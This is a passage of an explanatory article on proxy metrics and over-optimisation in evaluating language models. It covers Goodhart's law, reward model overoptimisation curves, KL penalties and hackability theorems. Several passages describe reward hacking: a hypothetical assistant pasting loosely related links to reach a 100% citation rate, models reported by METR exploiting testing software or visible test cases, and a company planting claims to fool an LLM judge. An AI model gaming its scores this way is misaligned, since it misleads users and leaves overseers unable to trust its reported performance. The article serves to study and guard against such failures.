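# Proxy metrics and over-optimisation in evaluating language model outputs

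## What a proxy measure is and how it comes to be over-optimised

A proxy measure is a quantity people measure because they can't directly measure what they care about. Schools use test scores to gauge learning, and central banks have used the money supply to gauge the state of an economy. People who evaluate language models also depend on proxies, since they have no instrument that directly measures whether a text is true and useful. A proxy often works tolerably well until someone tries to raise it. The score can then rise while the thing it stands for stays the same or gets worse.

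Suppose a team runs an assistant that answers tenants' questions about housing law. Tenants have complained that the assistant makes up rules, so the team requires a citation for every claim, meaning every statement that can be checked on its own. In January, 62% of claims have one. By June, after the team has rewritten the instructions and retrained the model, 100% do, and the team reports this to the charity that funds the service. A volunteer then quizzes fifty tenants and finds that they know no more about their rights than the January users did. One of them had asked how much notice a landlord must give, and the assistant had replied with a number of weeks and a link to a real government page about deposits.

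The team wants answers that are true, relevant and well supported, meaning that the text of the source backs the claim. This is its goal, and the citation rate is its proxy. The team could also pay a housing lawyer to read the answers and open every link. The lawyer's review would be its gold measure, a more expensive and more trusted measure used to check the proxy. "Gold" only means better than the proxy, since the lawyer will make mistakes and two lawyers will sometimes disagree. If each answer takes half an hour to review, the team can perhaps afford fifty a month. Counting links costs almost nothing and covers every answer, which is why the team wanted a proxy.

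The requirement may well have helped at first. Between 62% and, say, 85%, the assistant was adding links to claims that had a good source somewhere, and tenants benefited. The remaining claims had no source, or none that the assistant could find. An honest assistant can only drop such a claim or say that it doesn't know, but linking to a loosely related source raises the count just as well. Over-optimisation is what happens from then on, as the proxy keeps rising after the goal has stopped improving or started to fall. The later gains are easy to mistake for real improvement, partly because the early ones were real.

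The charity needs an audit that lets outsiders decide whether to trust the service. A test of form checks that an expected sign is present, as when the auditor samples answers and confirms that a link follows each claim. A test of substance checks that what the sign indicates is true, as when the auditor opens the link and looks for the notice period. The test of form is still useful, because a tenant can't easily check an answer without links. But the June assistant gets a perfect score on it and fails the test of substance on the deposits page.

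### How the pressure reaches the score

Optimisation pressure is how strongly training, selection or tuning pushes outputs towards a high score. It has several sources, and most look like ordinary good engineering, so a team can over-optimise a proxy without meaning to. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and the rewards developers use in training as related cases of one measurement problem. They argue that in both cases, selection or optimisation can expose a mismatch between the proxy and the target, but they do not claim that all the failures they collect have a single cause.

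A team can over-optimise a proxy measure just by choosing what to publish. It may have five versions of the assistant and release the one with the highest citation rate, or run three tests and report the most flattering one. In *Reforms as experiments* (1969), the American psychologist Donald Campbell observed that most administrators prefer evaluations whose outcomes they can control, especially when the outcomes will be published. Even without that preference, if five versions are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the top score overstates the quality of the version that received it. Readers of AI research often can't tell how much luck is involved. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

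A prompt is the text a model receives before it writes, including the developer's standing instructions. In prompt tuning, a developer might, for example, try twenty wordings on the same two hundred test questions and keep the one with the best score. "Cite a source after every sentence" will beat "cite a source where you have found one", even though the second is the better instruction.

The tenants' assistant, like most systems that cite sources, uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program looks for passages that seem relevant to the question, the software adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer. The model can cite a passage for a claim it did not draw from that passage. For example, if the search returns only the page on deposits, the model can still cite that page for a claim about something else.

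In best-of-n selection, the software samples n answers to a question and shows the user the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose one answer in ten has a link pasted after every claim, whether or not it fits, while the other nine each leave a claim or two without a link because the search found nothing. A tenant who gets a single answer has a 10% chance of seeing one with these pasted links. With n = 16, the chance that at least one answer has them is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, and the software always chooses such an answer if there is one. Selection therefore makes such answers common without any change to the model.

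In preference training, people choose the better of two answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers more like the winners. The proxy is whatever those people can notice in the time they have. For example, they can see a row of links at a glance without seeing what the linked pages contain. Because human comparisons are slow, developers often use an LLM judge to compare or grade answers. This is a language model that receives the question, the answer and grading instructions, and returns a verdict. Its verdict is also a proxy and has its own weaknesses.

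Reinforcement learning goes further, since it needs no examples of good answers, only a number (the reward) for each answer the model produces. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the training program samples a group of answers to the same question and rewards each one. It then adjusts the model so that answers with rewards above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. If the reward is the citation rate and four answers score 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, the average is 85%, so the last two become more likely. Each answer's increase is the same whether its extra links came from better reading or from pasting.

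Developers commonly restrain this process with a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. Training then aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model),

where β is a number that the developer sets, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The penalty applies to change of any kind, good or bad, so it limits how far the model moves without steering it towards the goal. It is also weakest against habits the model already had. If the reference model pasted links in one answer out of ten, a model that does so every time, and is otherwise the same, has a divergence of only ln 10, about 2.3, for a whole answer. A strange new way of writing that the old model almost never produced would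 cost far more.

None of these routes requires any person or system to intend to cheat. The filter keeps the top score, the training program follows the average, and the engineers each did something reasonable with the number they had. Some cases do look like cheating. Ulurmak and Kurban mention a report by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, in which systems exploited the testing software or visible test cases instead of completing the task. They present these as examples under particular conditions, not as evidence of how common such behaviour is. An evaluator who looks only for bad faith will miss cases like the pasted links, which involved none. The term reward hacking covers both kinds of case, since it means only that a model earns a high proxy score in training while doing worse on the goal.

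### Where the idea comes from

Economists and social scientists ran into this problem decades before there were language models to evaluate. The best known is Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In 1975 he spoke at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney about monetary targeting, the policy of steering an economy by holding the growth of money to a chosen figure. Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* describes the talk as fairly dry econometrics for an audience of mainly monetary economists. Goodhart remarked in the talk that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes".

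Goodhart (2018), in *goodharts law*, a first-person recollection reposted by a blog on central banking, calls his remark a humorous, throwaway line, but the observation behind it was serious. The oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 could be expected to weaken the old relationships somewhat, but the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets. That comparison gives the remark its force, though it rests on a small number of monetary series from very disturbed years. The claim is limited to a correlation that held while people merely observed it, and it involves no dishonesty.

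Campbell reached a broader conclusion, seemingly independently, since he had presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, a year before the Sydney conference. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) stated two "pessimistic laws" about social indicators such as crime rates. The first is that the more heavily people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. The second is that heavier use also makes the indicator more likely to damage the activity it was supposed to track. He limited the laws to "at least" the American scene and called his evidence predominantly anecdotal.

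Police clearance rates (the share of crimes solved) illustrate both laws. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could leave a complaint unrecorded until they had solved it, which distorted only the statistic. But the pressure also damaged justice itself when, as Campbell described from fieldwork by Skolnick, burglars got lighter sentences the more unsolved burglaries they confessed to, including some they had probably not committed. When an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases at the expense of the people who most needed help.

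Campbell's example from Texarkana is the most similar to the tenants' assistant. Private contractors there taught struggling pupils for pay that depended on each child's gain in test scores, and they turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that one test. Taken literally, they were right, just as the June assistant met its requirement. Campbell wrote that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lose this value when the scores become the aim of the teaching. Similarly, when nobody has told writers to cite, a high citation rate is probably some evidence of care.

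The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's study of audit in British universities. She drew on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had written in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and had called this Goodhart's law. Writers on AI, including Ulurmak and Kurban, mostly credit Goodhart with Strathern's sentence.

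The mix-up matters because the claims differ. Strathern was writing about examinations, where the more a good result becomes an expectation, the less well it separates candidates. That can happen without corruption or any loss of learning. If every assistant on the market gives a citation for every claim, the citation rate can't help anyone choose between them, even if every citation is genuine. Benchmarks become less useful in a similar way. Ulurmak and Kurban summarise a study of sixty widely used benchmarks in which twenty-nine showed high or very high saturation, with the leading models' scores too close together for small gaps to mean much.

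Her sentence also drops the qualifications in Goodhart's "will tend to" and Campbell's "the more". If a measure simply "ceases to be good", there is no room to ask how likely or how severe the damage is. Campbell's version is the most useful to someone designing an evaluation because it makes the damage a matter of degree. The team could have tracked that degree by sending the lawyer fifty answers a month from January onwards.

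In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power asked why audits had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, and traced the spread to political demands for accountability and control. He argued that auditors can't fully meet these demands. They seldom have the time or expertise to judge a surgeon's operations or a lecturer's teaching, so they examine the organisation's own system of control: whether a procedure exists, whether staff have documented it, and whether somebody signed the form. Power called such audits rituals of verification. They reassure people, but an organisation can pass one without anybody looking at the quality of its work. Strathern (2000), in *The Tyranny of Transparency*, found the same thing in British universities, where audits were supposed to test academics' performance but "everyone knows" that they tested how amenable academics were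 to being audited.

An audit of the kind Power described can fail without any optimisation pressure, because it may never have tracked the goal, whereas Goodhart's correlation was informative until people put pressure on it. Power distinguished two ways that organisations respond to audits. Some decouple the audit from the work by setting up a compliance office to deal with the auditors while the real work carries on as before. The tenants' assistant would be doing this if it wrote its answer first and a separate program then added the links. In other organisations the audit colonises the work, and people begin to do whatever leaves the best paper trail. An assistant trained this way would omit the advice that a tenant most needs, because no single page states it, and fill the answer with easily cited facts about deposits, all of which an auditor would find supported by their links.

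## Predicting how a measure will fail

The housing team found the fault in its citation rate only when a volunteer quizzed fifty tenants, but in January it could already have predicted much of the trouble. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes at least four mechanisms by which a proxy fails when someone optimises it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each suggests a question to ask about a measure before relying on it.

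The regressional variant comes from random error. No proxy correlates perfectly with the goal, so an answer can score highly because it is good or because error raised its score, and the top score usually reflects both. If an LLM judge's marks out of ten vary randomly by a point, the highest-marked of a thousand essays is probably good, but not as good as its mark suggests. An evaluator should therefore compare the size of the error with the real differences between answers.

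In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Among ordinary advice leaflets, those with shorter sentences are probably easier to follow. A program that searches millions of drafts for the shortest average sentence will end up with something like "Pay rent. Keep receipt. Ask council." Nobody had checked how well tenants understood leaflets like that. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the problem to extrapolation and adds that the change can be sharp, which makes it harder to anticipate than regressional error. To predict this failure, an evaluator needs to find out whether optimisation will produce answers unlike any in the pilot.

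The causal variant arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example. Long answers may tend to be better because an informative answer needs more words. If a scoring model learns to reward length, selecting answers by its scores yields longer answers that are no better. An evaluator can test for this by changing only the feature that the measure counts and checking whether a trusted reader rates the answer higher.

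In the adversarial variant, whoever or whatever produces the answers works against the measure. For example, a company whose assistant is ranked by an LLM judge could add to every answer a claim that a solicitor has checked it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this variant out of its experiments, on the grounds that the models involved weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy, and warned that its results might not hold for models that were. The cases METR reported, in which systems exploited the testing software, suggest that evaluators can no longer assume models lack this ability, so it matters who knows how the scoring works.

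The same symptom can fit several of the four variants. The link to the deposits page could be a causal failure, if links and accuracy went together only because careful writing produces both. It could also be an extremal failure, since no January version had come near 100%. Ulurmak and Kurban call the variants "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", and ask for evidence of the mechanism. The team could get some of that evidence by adding links to January's answers, changing nothing else, and asking the lawyer to rate them again.

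### How much of a gain to believe

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Write the score as M = G + e, where G is the goal and e is the error. Let both be standard normal variables, meaning that they follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let them be independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. An average answer has a score of 0 and a goal value of 0. Because the goal and the error contribute equally to the spread of scores, a high score is on average half goal and half error:

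E[G | M = m] = m/2.

Now suppose the software samples 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average, and the standard deviation of M is √2, or about 1.41, so the selected answer's score is about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6 on average. Its expected goal value is half that, about 2.3. The user still gets a far better answer than the average one, but a developer who reports the 4.6 as quality overstates the improvement by a factor of two.

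For other amounts of error, the share of the gain that is real is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)), where Var is the variance (the standard deviation squared). If the error's standard deviation were a third of the goal's, 90% of the gain would be real. The team needs the lawyer's ratings to find this share. Scoring the same answers twice isn't enough, because a judge that overrates long answers will overrate them both times.

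According to *Embedded Agency*, this seems the easiest variant to beat, since Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. In the example, the correction halves every score. This corrects the published figure but leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so the software still picks the same one. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others. For example, an answer with three claims, all supported, may well be worse than one with twenty-nine out of thirty supported, because three claims are very little evidence.

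Real errors are seldom independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, keep the normal curves but let the goal and the error vary together. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance (positive when they rise together), the expected goal rises with the score at the rate

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the rate is the ½ above. The rate is positive whenever the goal varies more than the error, so the expected goal always rises with the score. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the rate is −¼, and selection does harm from the first step. But such a proxy is negatively correlated with the goal even before selection, so a modest pilot should reveal the problem.

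In the favourable normal case, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign, the goal keeps improving as the selection threshold rises, but the correlation between score and goal *among the selected answers* shrinks towards zero. This is because the selected answers' scores all lie within a narrow band, while their quality still varies about as much as before. A team that looks only at its top fifty answers and finds no relation between score and quality therefore can't conclude that selection achieved nothing.

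### When a few errors are very large

Under a normal curve, an error of five standard deviations hardly ever happens. Errors in judging text needn't be so well behaved. Take the same example and suppose that one answer in 200 contains a phrase that the judge misreads as proof of accuracy, earning it ten extra points whatever its quality. Averages for the winning answer then come out as follows:

| Answers sampled | Score, normal error only | Goal, normal error only | Score, with rare misreading | Goal, with rare misreading |
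|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 0.8 |

The chance that at least one answer contains the phrase is 8% with 16 samples, 39% with 100, and 99% with 1,000. With 1,000, the software almost always chooses from about five misread answers, so the score rises while performance on the goal falls. A pilot would give little warning, because across all answers the misreading lowers the correlation between score and goal only from 0.71 to 0.63.

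In the example every large error has the same size. An error has a heavy tail when ever larger values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve, so harder selection keeps turning up bigger mistakes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what this does to M = G + e when the error is independent of the goal. They define a weak regime, in which score and goal become uncorrelated among the top-scoring items, and a strong regime, in which the correlation there turns negative. (Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where selection drives the goal to its minimum.)

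If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential curve, the goal improves as selection tightens and then levels off. If the error follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, the goal improves and then drops back to where it would have been without selection. It drops because a poor answer needs a larger error than a good one to pass the selection threshold, and with a power law a larger error tends to overshoot by more. The highest scores therefore belong disproportionately to the worse answers. If the goal has the heavier tail, it neither levels off nor drops. The top scores then come mostly from outstanding answers, and the measure gets more reliable as selection tightens.

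El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from the unfavourable cases. If ρ is the overall correlation between score and goal, selecting a smaller fraction of answers than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This limit is about half the answers at ρ = 0.9 and about 14% at ρ = 0.99, which is roughly the fraction that best-of-seven selection keeps. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

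These alarming figures depend on particular assumptions. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the paper's rough condition at ρ = 0.99 allows selecting one answer in about fifty billion. In one plotted case where the goal also follows a power law, the measure starts to fail only at around one in four million. The limited goal seems to describe factual questions better, since an answer about a notice period can't be much better than correct, clear and complete.

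They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly past content shapes a user's preferences. Across the 100,000 versions of the algorithm they sampled, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure achieved 986 on the goal, while the best available version would have achieved 56,539. They don't offer this as evidence about real systems, but it shows that a strong overall correlation doesn't guarantee that the top scorer on the measure will do well on the goal.

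### Why a KL penalty may not help

The KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, may not contain the damage when scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with such scores, for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, there is a version of the model that reaches the target within the budget.

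Suppose scores have no upper limit and follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the starting model produces a score above t with probability 1/t³. If the model changes so that 1% of its answers score above 1,000, the average score rises by about 10 or more, and the KL divergence is only about 0.15. If instead one answer in 100,000 scores above a million, the average again rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. The penalty for the same gain shrinks because it depends on how much probability has moved, not on how extreme the scores are. Without a heavy tail, for example if the probability of a score above t were e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

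If the extreme scores are all error, the model's answers are on average no better than before training, however high the reported score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also proved that relaxing the penalty raises the goal's expected value without limit if the goal has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal.

They examined two open reward models, which are trained to score answers as people would, to find out which case applies in practice. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random strings and some written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, though one set of random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The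 tails looked light, although a search can't rule out worse cases among more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* documented over-optimisation with small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because error and quality aren't independent, and they constructed a case where that alone is enough to cause it. Suppose the judge scores excellent and terrible answers exactly right and makes mistakes only about middling ones. The mistakes are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality. If they are large enough, the highest scores still come almost entirely from middling answers, and quality stops improving however high the score goes.

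A developer can avoid the catastrophic case by capping the score, but a cap doesn't remove any dependence between error and quality. The citation rate, for example, can't exceed 100%, yet pasted links easily raised it to 100%.

### What the measure leaves out

The measure discussed so far captures the whole goal imperfectly. Many measures instead capture one part of the goal accurately and omit the rest. For example, a citation rate doesn't show whether the tenant can understand the answer.

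The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied the human version of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They modelled a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder for the worker, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. When the unmeasured task is essential, the employer may do best to pay a flat wage. That conclusion depends on the tasks competing for effort, and on the worker being willing to do a reasonable amount of both without a bonus.

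In a two-hundred-word answer, citable facts and practical explanation compete for space, much as tasks compete for a worker's effort. A model that already gives tolerable answers before anyone rewards citations is somewhat like the worker on a flat wage. The economists' result suggests weakening the reward for citations when nobody can measure the explanation, whereas teams usually strengthen it when a score is disappointing.

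*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an artificial system that optimises a proxy for what people care about. People value several attributes of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but a shared resource limits the total. The system raises the proxy step by step. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could give up a little more of it to raise the proxy further.

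Their example is a feed of recommended content with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only the first two. Suppose the feed starts with 1 unit of each measured attribute and 7 of each unmeasured one, a total of 16. As the system shifts resources to the measured attributes, all four reach 5 and the total rises to 20, so a team that stopped there would have gained from using the incomplete measure. If the system continues until the measured attributes reach about 7.1 each and the others fall to zero, the total drops to about 14, even though the proxy has risen throughout, from 2 to about 14.

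If no attribute can go below zero, the loss stops when the omitted attribute reaches zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large exactly when the omitted attribute can fall far enough and no abundance of one attribute can make up for unlimited losses in another.

The model's assumptions suggest when it applies to text. The trade-off begins only once the resource runs out, so a weak assistant could improve its citations and explanations together for a long time. The model also assumes that the proxy is optimised as far as possible and that the designer never changes it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later relax the second assumption and show that a designer who updates the proxy as the attributes shift can do better. The housing team, for example, could reward citations until most answers have them and then reward clarity.

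### Whether any proxy is safe to push without limit

An evaluator might hope to find a proxy that is incomplete but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when one exists. They work with policies, a policy being a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, that means the probability of each possible next piece of text. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of policy π, and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

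J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

They proved that when the choice includes every stationary stochastic policy (every rule that may choose at random and depends only on the present situation), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant, and so ranks no policy above another, or the two rank all policies identically. The same is true when the choice is restricted to policies with nearly the best proxy score, or to those that hardly ever act at random.

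A proxy can rank individual answers correctly and still rank models wrongly by average score. Suppose a lawyer values a poor answer at 0, a decent one at 6 and an excellent one at 10, while the proxy scores them 0, 5 and 10. One model always gives the decent answer, and another gives the excellent answer 55% of the time and the poor one 45% of the time. The first model averages higher on the lawyer's values (6 to 5.5), but the second averages higher on the proxy (5.5 to 5). To rule out every such reversal, the proxy must match the relative sizes of the gaps between answers as well as their order.

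The restrictions are looser for a finite list of policies, such as the versions of an assistant a team might release. Skalse and colleagues proved that in this case there is a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies must not all lie on one line in the space that describes their behaviour. Two versions always lie on one line, and a measure that scores them differently ranks them either correctly or in reverse.

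Even if a safe proxy exists, a team may not have found it. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true values of cleaning them are 1, 1.5 and 2. Giving one point per room is unhackable. If cleaning the kitchen is worth 3, the same scoring is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, scores higher than cleaning the kitchen. A marking scheme that gives one point each for naming the right rule, citing it and stating the deadline has the same weakness if a wrong deadline could make the tenant lose their home.

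### How far to take the pessimism

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw on results like these to argue that some gap between what developers intend and what training produces is unavoidable. They add that the strong regime is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems.

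Their claim about the breaking point is well founded, because that point depends on the rarest and largest errors, which a pilot is unlikely to contain. If the lawyer checks 200 answers and finds no gross misjudgement, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a best-of-16 selection would have a 21% chance of including such an answer, and a best-of-1,000 selection would almost certainly include one. A team can still watch for the breaking point by checking its gold measure as the pressure increases. The checks have to be frequent, because in experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, the true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

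The claim about the default has much less support. The theorems show what follows from each kind of error, but not how common each kind is, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. Skalse and colleagues describe a study by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for a range of reinforcement-learning tasks and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. That is worryingly often, but nine settings chosen by researchers interested in the problem can't establish a general rate.

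Much of the mathematics also concerns limits, where a threshold grows without bound or a penalty shrinks to zero. A team choosing the best of sixteen answers is far from either limit. Hackability means only that a harmful change exists, and Skalse and colleagues stress that training is far from guaranteed to find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that their definition is too restrictive, because it can't distinguish a reasonable proxy from one unrelated to the goal.

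A proxy can stay useful when it is optimised only lightly, when its errors are thin-tailed and not concentrated in bad answers, and when there are few options to choose from. Manheim and Garrabrant also argue that the importance of these effects depends on how much optimisation power is applied to the proxy. A citation rate may be adequate for ranking three hand-written prompts, but using it as a training reward over a million answers requires much stronger evidence. The number of options can also grow without anybody noticing. Choosing among five versions, twenty prompts and sixteen samples per answer means selecting from 1,600 combinations, even if each engineer makes only a modest choice.

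### Questions to ask before adopting a measure

- What do you want from an answer that the measure doesn't count, and how far could it fall before anyone noticed?
- If you change only the counted feature in twenty answers, does a trusted reader rate them any higher?
- What is the worst single misjudgement the measure has made? Look at the largest disagreements with the gold measure as well as the correlation.
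- Does the measure overrate bad answers more than good ones?
- How many candidates will the score choose among, counting versions, prompts and samples, and how many did the pilot cover?
- Who knows how the scoring works, and could a model learn it during training?
- How often will someone check the gold measure as the pressure rises, and who has the authority to stop or change the proxy?

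## Measuring how far the score has drifted from the goal

A team can find where its proxy stops helping by optimising for it harder in steps and checking each step against the gold measure. Suppose the housing team's software samples 1, 4, 16 and then 64 answers to each of a hundred questions, each time keeping the answer with the highest proxy score. At each setting, the team averages the proxy score and the lawyer's rating over the kept answers. Both averages will probably rise at first. If the average rating levels off or falls between 16 and 64 while the average score keeps rising, over-optimisation has begun somewhere in that range.

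The two measures have to cover the same answers. If the lawyer rated a random sample of all the model's answers, her average rating would be about the same at every value of n, because best-of-n doesn't change the model. The questions should also stay the same, and she shouldn't know which value of n produced an answer. For a model in training, the team compares checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals) instead of values of n.

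### The curves for reward models

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this drift in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and several later studies copy their design. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In each pair of answers, they labelled the one this model scored higher as the better answer. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels and serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored its answers with the 6-billion-parameter model as the gold measure.

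Their measure of pressure was d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in the gold score closely followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and

d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are numbers they estimated from the data. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how soon the losses overtake the gains. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = e^(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law: optimised answers no longer resemble the ones the proxy learned from.

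"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tried several formulas and kept the two that fitted the data, without deriving either from a theory. The best-of-n formula has better evidence because it was chosen using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested up to 60,000. The paper predicts that the reinforcement-learning formula will fail near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Optimisation caused less drift when the proxy reward model was larger, and b fell smoothly as its size increased. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model being optimised had little effect on the drift. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

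A KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any given KL distance from the starting model, the penalty did not improve the gold score, though Gao and colleagues warn that this might change with other training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the model much further in KL than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be used to choose a limit for the other.

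### Choosing where to stop

For best-of-n, the usual formula is KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes this as an upper bound. The true divergence is smaller when the model often gives the same answer, and zero for every n when it always does. The formula is close enough for long answers that hardly ever repeat.

This example uses invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.3, and assumes a proxy gain of 1.2d. Gains are in standard deviations of the starting model's scores.

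| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 2.14 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.66 |

Increasing the number of samples from 64 to 1,000 raises the proxy score by more than a third but makes the answers worse. The gold gain peaks at d = 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, or about 43 samples, and would fall back to zero at around 180,000 samples.

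The team should probably stop well before 43 samples. With 16, it gets 96% of the largest possible gain for little more than a third of the computation, and it has some protection if it has misjudged the curve. If b were 0.4, the peak would be at about 12 samples, and 16 would still give 99% of the largest possible gain, while 64 would give 82%.

The curve is easy to misjudge because ratings are noisy. If the lawyer rates fifty answers at each setting, the standard error of the difference between two settings is about 0.2, which is more than the fall from 0.83 to 0.66. She would need to rate about 270 answers at each setting for that fall to equal two standard errors. Using the same questions at every setting reduces the noise somewhat.

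The team can also combine the ratings from all its settings. Dividing the gold gain by d gives a − b·d, which is a straight line when plotted against d. In the example, the line is at 0.76 for n = 4 and 0.47 for n = 64, and these two points determine a and b. With real ratings, the team would fit the line to every setting and then check its chosen n on fresh questions, because the best-looking setting did well partly by chance. The line is unreliable beyond the largest n tested, where a rare but very large scoring error could dominate the results.

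When it is practical to score every answer with the gold measure, as it is with a large reward model, one pool of answers per question is enough to estimate best-of-n results for every n. For example, a pool of four answers contains six pairs. The answer with the highest proxy score wins three of them, the next wins two and the third wins one. The average of their gold scores, weighted by 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, is therefore the expected gold score for best-of-two. Gao and colleagues used this method to get results for all intermediate values of n.

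### What later studies confirmed and changed

Using a synthetic gold model made the original experiment affordable, but the curves show only how far one model's scores drifted from another's. If both models overrate long answers, any extra length counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated. They add that their setup leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they want, for example when a labeller chooses an answer that merely looks right. Both problems would make the measured drift too small.

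*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with newer models, a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per question. It examined how the safe amount of pressure depends on M, the number of comparisons the proxy was trained on, which Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe cleanly. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold gain at any n grew very slowly, roughly in proportion to √(ln M).

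The reason is fairly simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the best a proxy can do with them is to identify the best of those answers. If quality follows a normal curve, the best of N answers is only about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average. Aouad and colleagues proved that the gold gain can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

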